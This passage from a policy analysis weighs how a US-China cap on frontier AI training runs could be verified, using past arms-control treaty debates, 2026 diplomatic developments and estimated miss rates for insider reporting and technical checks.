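The agreement most relevant to the asymmetry argument, a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, never reached the Senate. Negotiators in Geneva worked on it from 1995 and had a draft of about 210 pages by 2001. The draft would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and the facilities best suited to making weapons, accept occasional visits to check that the declarations were complete, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

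On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would put American national security and business secrets at risk.

The argument about cheaters was that a government could make germ weapons in an undeclared building or in an ordinary vaccine plant. Inspectors visiting declared facilities would see equipment that looked legitimate. If they came to investigate an accusation, the state would have had time to clean up, as the Soviet hosts did before the 1991 visits. A visit that found nothing would prove very little and might make a cheating state look honest.

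The argument about secrets was that the United States had more to declare than any other country. It had large biodefence programmes and the world's leading biotechnology industry, so honest declarations would bring many visits to American laboratories. Visitors might learn which germs American vaccines could not stop, or how a company grew a valuable strain. The burden would fall mostly on states that declared everything, because a cheating state could leave the offending facility out of its declaration.

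European allies and other supporters of the protocol had serious replies. The draft let the host control what visitors saw, and international inspectors had worked under similar rules in American commercial chemical plants since May 2000. Visits could also make cheating harder, because a state would have to keep secret work out of every declared site and maintain a convincing cover story. Some critics added that American negotiators had weakened the visits to protect industry, and that Washington was now rejecting the draft partly because the visits were weak.

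Other interests affected the outcome. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. American drug companies disliked the visits, several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological equipment, and the new Bush administration was sceptical of multilateral treaties. Secret biodefence projects, which *The New York Times* revealed that September, gave officials a further reason to avoid declarations.

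That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The convention still has no inspectorate, so the rejection protected American laboratories but did not solve the original problem of catching cheaters.

The same objection would apply to an AI agreement that relied on declarations and insiders. American companies would declare their training runs and American employees would expose their companies' mistakes, while a Chinese military project would be neither declared nor exposed. The objection would be weaker against an agreement that could find undeclared chips, because a frontier training run needs far more conspicuous equipment than germ weapons do.

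| Decision | Result | Main doubt about verification | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Approved, 93 to 5 | Hidden missiles | Cheating would gain little, and Moscow gave up more |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Approved, 74 to 26 | Small-scale production | Industry support, and American stocks already due for destruction |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Rejected, 48 to 51 | Very small or muffled tests | Reliability of American warheads, and party conflict |
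| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | President's officials rejected it | Undeclared and dual-use laboratories | Biodefence secrets, drug companies and export controls |

### Why adequacy is a political judgement

The Senate accepted a serious gap in monitoring small-scale chemical production, then two years later rejected a treaty partly because of a gap in monitoring small nuclear tests. The quality of the monitoring cannot explain both votes. Drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues more generally that technical evidence can establish what instruments detect and how often they raise false alarms, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

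One of his examples is the muffling of nuclear tests. If a state explodes a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the ground shakes less and the test is harder to detect. The method is real, but its usefulness depends on the geology, whether anyone notices the digging, and whether radioactive gas leaks out. Opponents of a test ban could assume everything went well for the cheat, while supporters could emphasise how much might go wrong. Both sides were making technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science.

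An AI cap would invite the same argument over how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some challenges to reveal real defects and others to be attempts to block the agreement by demanding impossible engineering. To help tell them apart, he suggests that both sides test evasion methods together before settling their negotiating positions, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear explosions long before the test ban treaty, but its work took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

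Even with good tests, a senator would still have to make a judgement. Testers would need about 300 successful detections in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that a method misses no more than 1 per cent of violations, because 0.99^300 is about 5 per cent. They could run 300 trials with forged training records, but nobody would build 300 hidden data centres for testing. Fourteen trials without a failure would show, with the same confidence, only that the miss rate was below about 20 per cent.

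### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The 2026 talks have not reached the stage where anyone must decide what is adequate. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May and established it during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the countries would also open a channel for incidents. The White House did not define an incident.

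Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position would make an international inspectorate hard to propose but would not rule out checks that the two governments ran themselves.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the countries. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff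 the incident channel or what should happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

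None of this limits training, so no one yet needs to verify a cap, and each government can see for itself whether the other attends a meeting. The incident channel could eventually raise a compliance question, because a state might not report an incident that it should. American outsiders have already published detailed accounts of incidents at American companies, while an unreported Chinese incident would be more likely to stay secret. The channel may therefore be the first arrangement to test this reporting asymmetry, at fairly low stakes, but only if the governments agree on what they must report.

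Either side would need to verify the military pledge before relying on it. This would be extremely difficult, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a program approved the launch. An officer who had seen the software might know, but military insiders of this kind have stayed silent in the past.

Members of Congress have been more specific than the administration about checking compliance. On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. In their letter, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, said they were unsure how consistently China applied its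 own testing rules, and cited American-Soviet nuclear agreements as proof that rivals can verify limits. A treaty would need 50 more Senate votes even if all 17 supported it.

Republican leaders have not rejected every limit. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said in *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". A cap that bound only the United States would not meet that condition, so Thune's position makes Chinese compliance central, though he did not mention China in that remark.

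Mistrust has grown on both sides. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy the output of American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. A senator who believes it would start by assuming that Chinese companies break rules and that Beijing lets them.

### Three ways to verify a cap

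The table below compares three ways to verify the agreement described earlier, in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and keep each one under a cap. The comparison is for a hidden run that lasts a year and that 300 people know about. It uses the earlier reporting rates and two assumptions, that technical checks independently miss 5 per cent of hidden runs in either country and that a reporting channel makes insiders ten times as likely to report.

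| Package | Chance of missing a Chinese run | Chance of missing a run at an American company |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 97% | 5% |
| Technical checks only | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Technical checks and a reciprocal channel | 3.7% | Close to zero |

The figures for technical checks alone include the few insiders who would talk anyway, since no agreement can stop American employees from calling a reporter. The gap between the two countries is the technical miss rate multiplied by the reporting asymmetry, which here is 5 per cent of 92 percentage points, or 4.6 points. If technical checks missed half of all hidden runs, the gap would be 46 points. Better technical checks therefore narrow the gap even if Chinese insiders are no more willing to report.

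A sceptical senator would say that an agreement relying only on insiders lets China inspect the United States through the American press and gives the United States almost nothing in return. The 2001 objection to the biological weapons protocol would apply in full. The best reply is that the arrangement could start quickly, would cost little, and might catch companies that cheat without their government's approval. It might be enough for exchanging safety practices, where an undetected breach would do limited harm, but a cap on frontier training that relied on it would fail Nitze's test.

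To change the senator's mind, intelligence agencies would have to show in a classified briefing that Chinese insiders had repeatedly revealed protected state projects within months. The public record contains no such case. A staged test would not help much. Beijing could arrange a harmless hidden run and let someone report it, but its staff might speak only because they knew the government wanted them to.

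If the agreement relied only on technical checks, the likely objection is that they would miss any data centre China did not declare. A senator could point out that a million or so AI chips may remain untraced, and that several of the best checks are still designs or small pilots. Senators close to the intelligence agencies would add that inspectors who can find a hidden cluster in China can also find a classified one in the United States.

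Supporters could reply that if the cap is high enough, a hidden cluster would have to be large to exceed it, and that chip records, electricity data, satellites and inspections give several chances to find it before the run ends. On secrecy, they could reply that checks can reveal only whether a run stayed below the cap, and that much about American AI is already public.

The most persuasive evidence would be a realistic exercise. One American team could hide 20,000 chips somewhere in the United States, with a false purpose and their own power supply, while another tried to find them within five months using only the records and access that China would allow. Several successes would show that hidden sites can be found, though they would not prove a 1 per cent miss rate. If the search failed, the negotiators would learn what additional access to demand. The senator would also want a high share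 of existing Chinese chips traced to known buildings before the cap took effect.

**Technical checks and a reciprocal reporting channel.** This package detects the most violations, but it may be harder to approve than technical checks alone. Inspectors working for China would meet privately with engineers from leading American companies several times a year. Concern that Chinese intelligence could exploit this contact would make the meetings harder to defend.

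The United States could not easily protect itself with an exception that sent American insiders' reports through Washington first. China could demand the same exception, and Chinese insiders would stay silent if their reports had to go through Beijing first.

The best reply is that insiders can catch what instruments miss, such as forged records or a chip with a hidden flaw, and that a company's staff may speak up when Beijing itself wants to comply. But the table suggests that the channel would help little in detecting a hidden state project. It reduces the chance of missing one from 4.9 to 3.7 per cent, and negotiators could achieve the same by cutting the technical miss rate from 5 to about 3.8 per cent. If senators object strongly to the channel, its supporters should probably trade it for better access to chip records and suspected sites.

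A limited trial could show whether that judgement is too pessimistic. Staff from a neutral country could interview volunteers at a few companies on both sides, only about declared commercial runs. The senator would want to know whether Beijing let the visits continue after someone criticised an employer, whether anyone suffered for attending, and whether American counterintelligence officers caught the interviewers asking about anything beyond those runs.

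### When imperfect verification is better than no limit

If the United States rejected the agreement, China could legally train models larger than the cap would have allowed, and Washington would have fewer ways to find out. A fair comparison therefore weighs the risk of undetected cheating under the agreement against the danger of a race in which neither side accepts a limit.

Let c be the chance that China cheats and m the chance that the United States misses it. Let L be the harm to the United States if it keeps to the cap while China secretly gets ahead, and R the harm from an unlimited race. If we ignore the cost of inspections and the harm from violations that are caught, the agreement is better for the United States when c × m × L is less than R.

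If c is 20 per cent and m is 4.9 per cent, the chance of undetected cheating is about 1 per cent. The agreement is then worth having unless falling secretly behind would be more than about 100 times as harmful as the race. If insiders were the only means of detection, m would be 97 per cent and this threshold would fall to about five times. It could fall further, because a state that expects to escape detection is more likely to cheat. If weak verification raised c to 80 per cent, the threshold would be only about 1.3 times.

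This explains why two senators could accept the same estimate of the miss rate and vote differently. A senator who thinks an unlimited race could end in catastrophe for everyone would tolerate a good deal of cheating, while one who shares Trump's reported view that fear of AI is a hoax would see little harm in the race and reject almost any cap. Daley adds that if a modest lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

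In December 1974 the Senate unanimously approved the Biological Weapons Convention, which had essentially no verification and gave the United States no right to inspect anything. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons, so joining did not require American officials to give up any weapon they wanted, and other countries' promises looked like an added benefit. The Soviet Union then broke the convention by building biological weapons on an enormous scale, and the treaty did not protect the United States from them.

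A similar situation could arise with AI if the United States stopped first. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reported on 7 December that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China. If Congress imposed such a pause for domestic reasons, the United States would give up little more by accepting a poorly verified Chinese promise. But L would still be large, because powerful AI would remain useful to any state that secretly kept developing it. Slotkin also proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Its members could study classified estimates of China's compliance long before a vote, an opportunity that the rushed debate of 1999 did not allow.

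The government can also reduce L directly. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water on condition that the United States kept testing underground, maintained its laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Under an AI cap, the United States could similarly keep research teams together and enough chips available to start a matching run soon after discovering a violation. These preparations would shorten the response time in Nitze's test, though Beijing could see them as preparations to cheat.

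Opponents of imperfect verification argue, with good reason, that it can create false confidence. A government that has signed an agreement may spend less on watching for violations, or hesitate to announce one because it would then have to act. The United States did not publicly accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty until six years after the first Russian tests. An AI agreement would have to specify in advance what evidence would let each side suspend its obligations, and set a deadline for deciding.

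The two states could also choose an agreement weaker than a strict cap. Daley describes one that would require both to declare and monitor large runs but let the runs continue. Hiding a run would bring less advantage than under a cap, because the other side would not be holding back its own development. Senators who rejected a cap might accept this agreement, and the two governments could use it to learn how well their checks work.

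China would also have to accept the terms. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to slow down if that would leave it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Since Thune wants the United States to stay ahead, the two countries could fail to agree on a cap even if both knew how to verify it.
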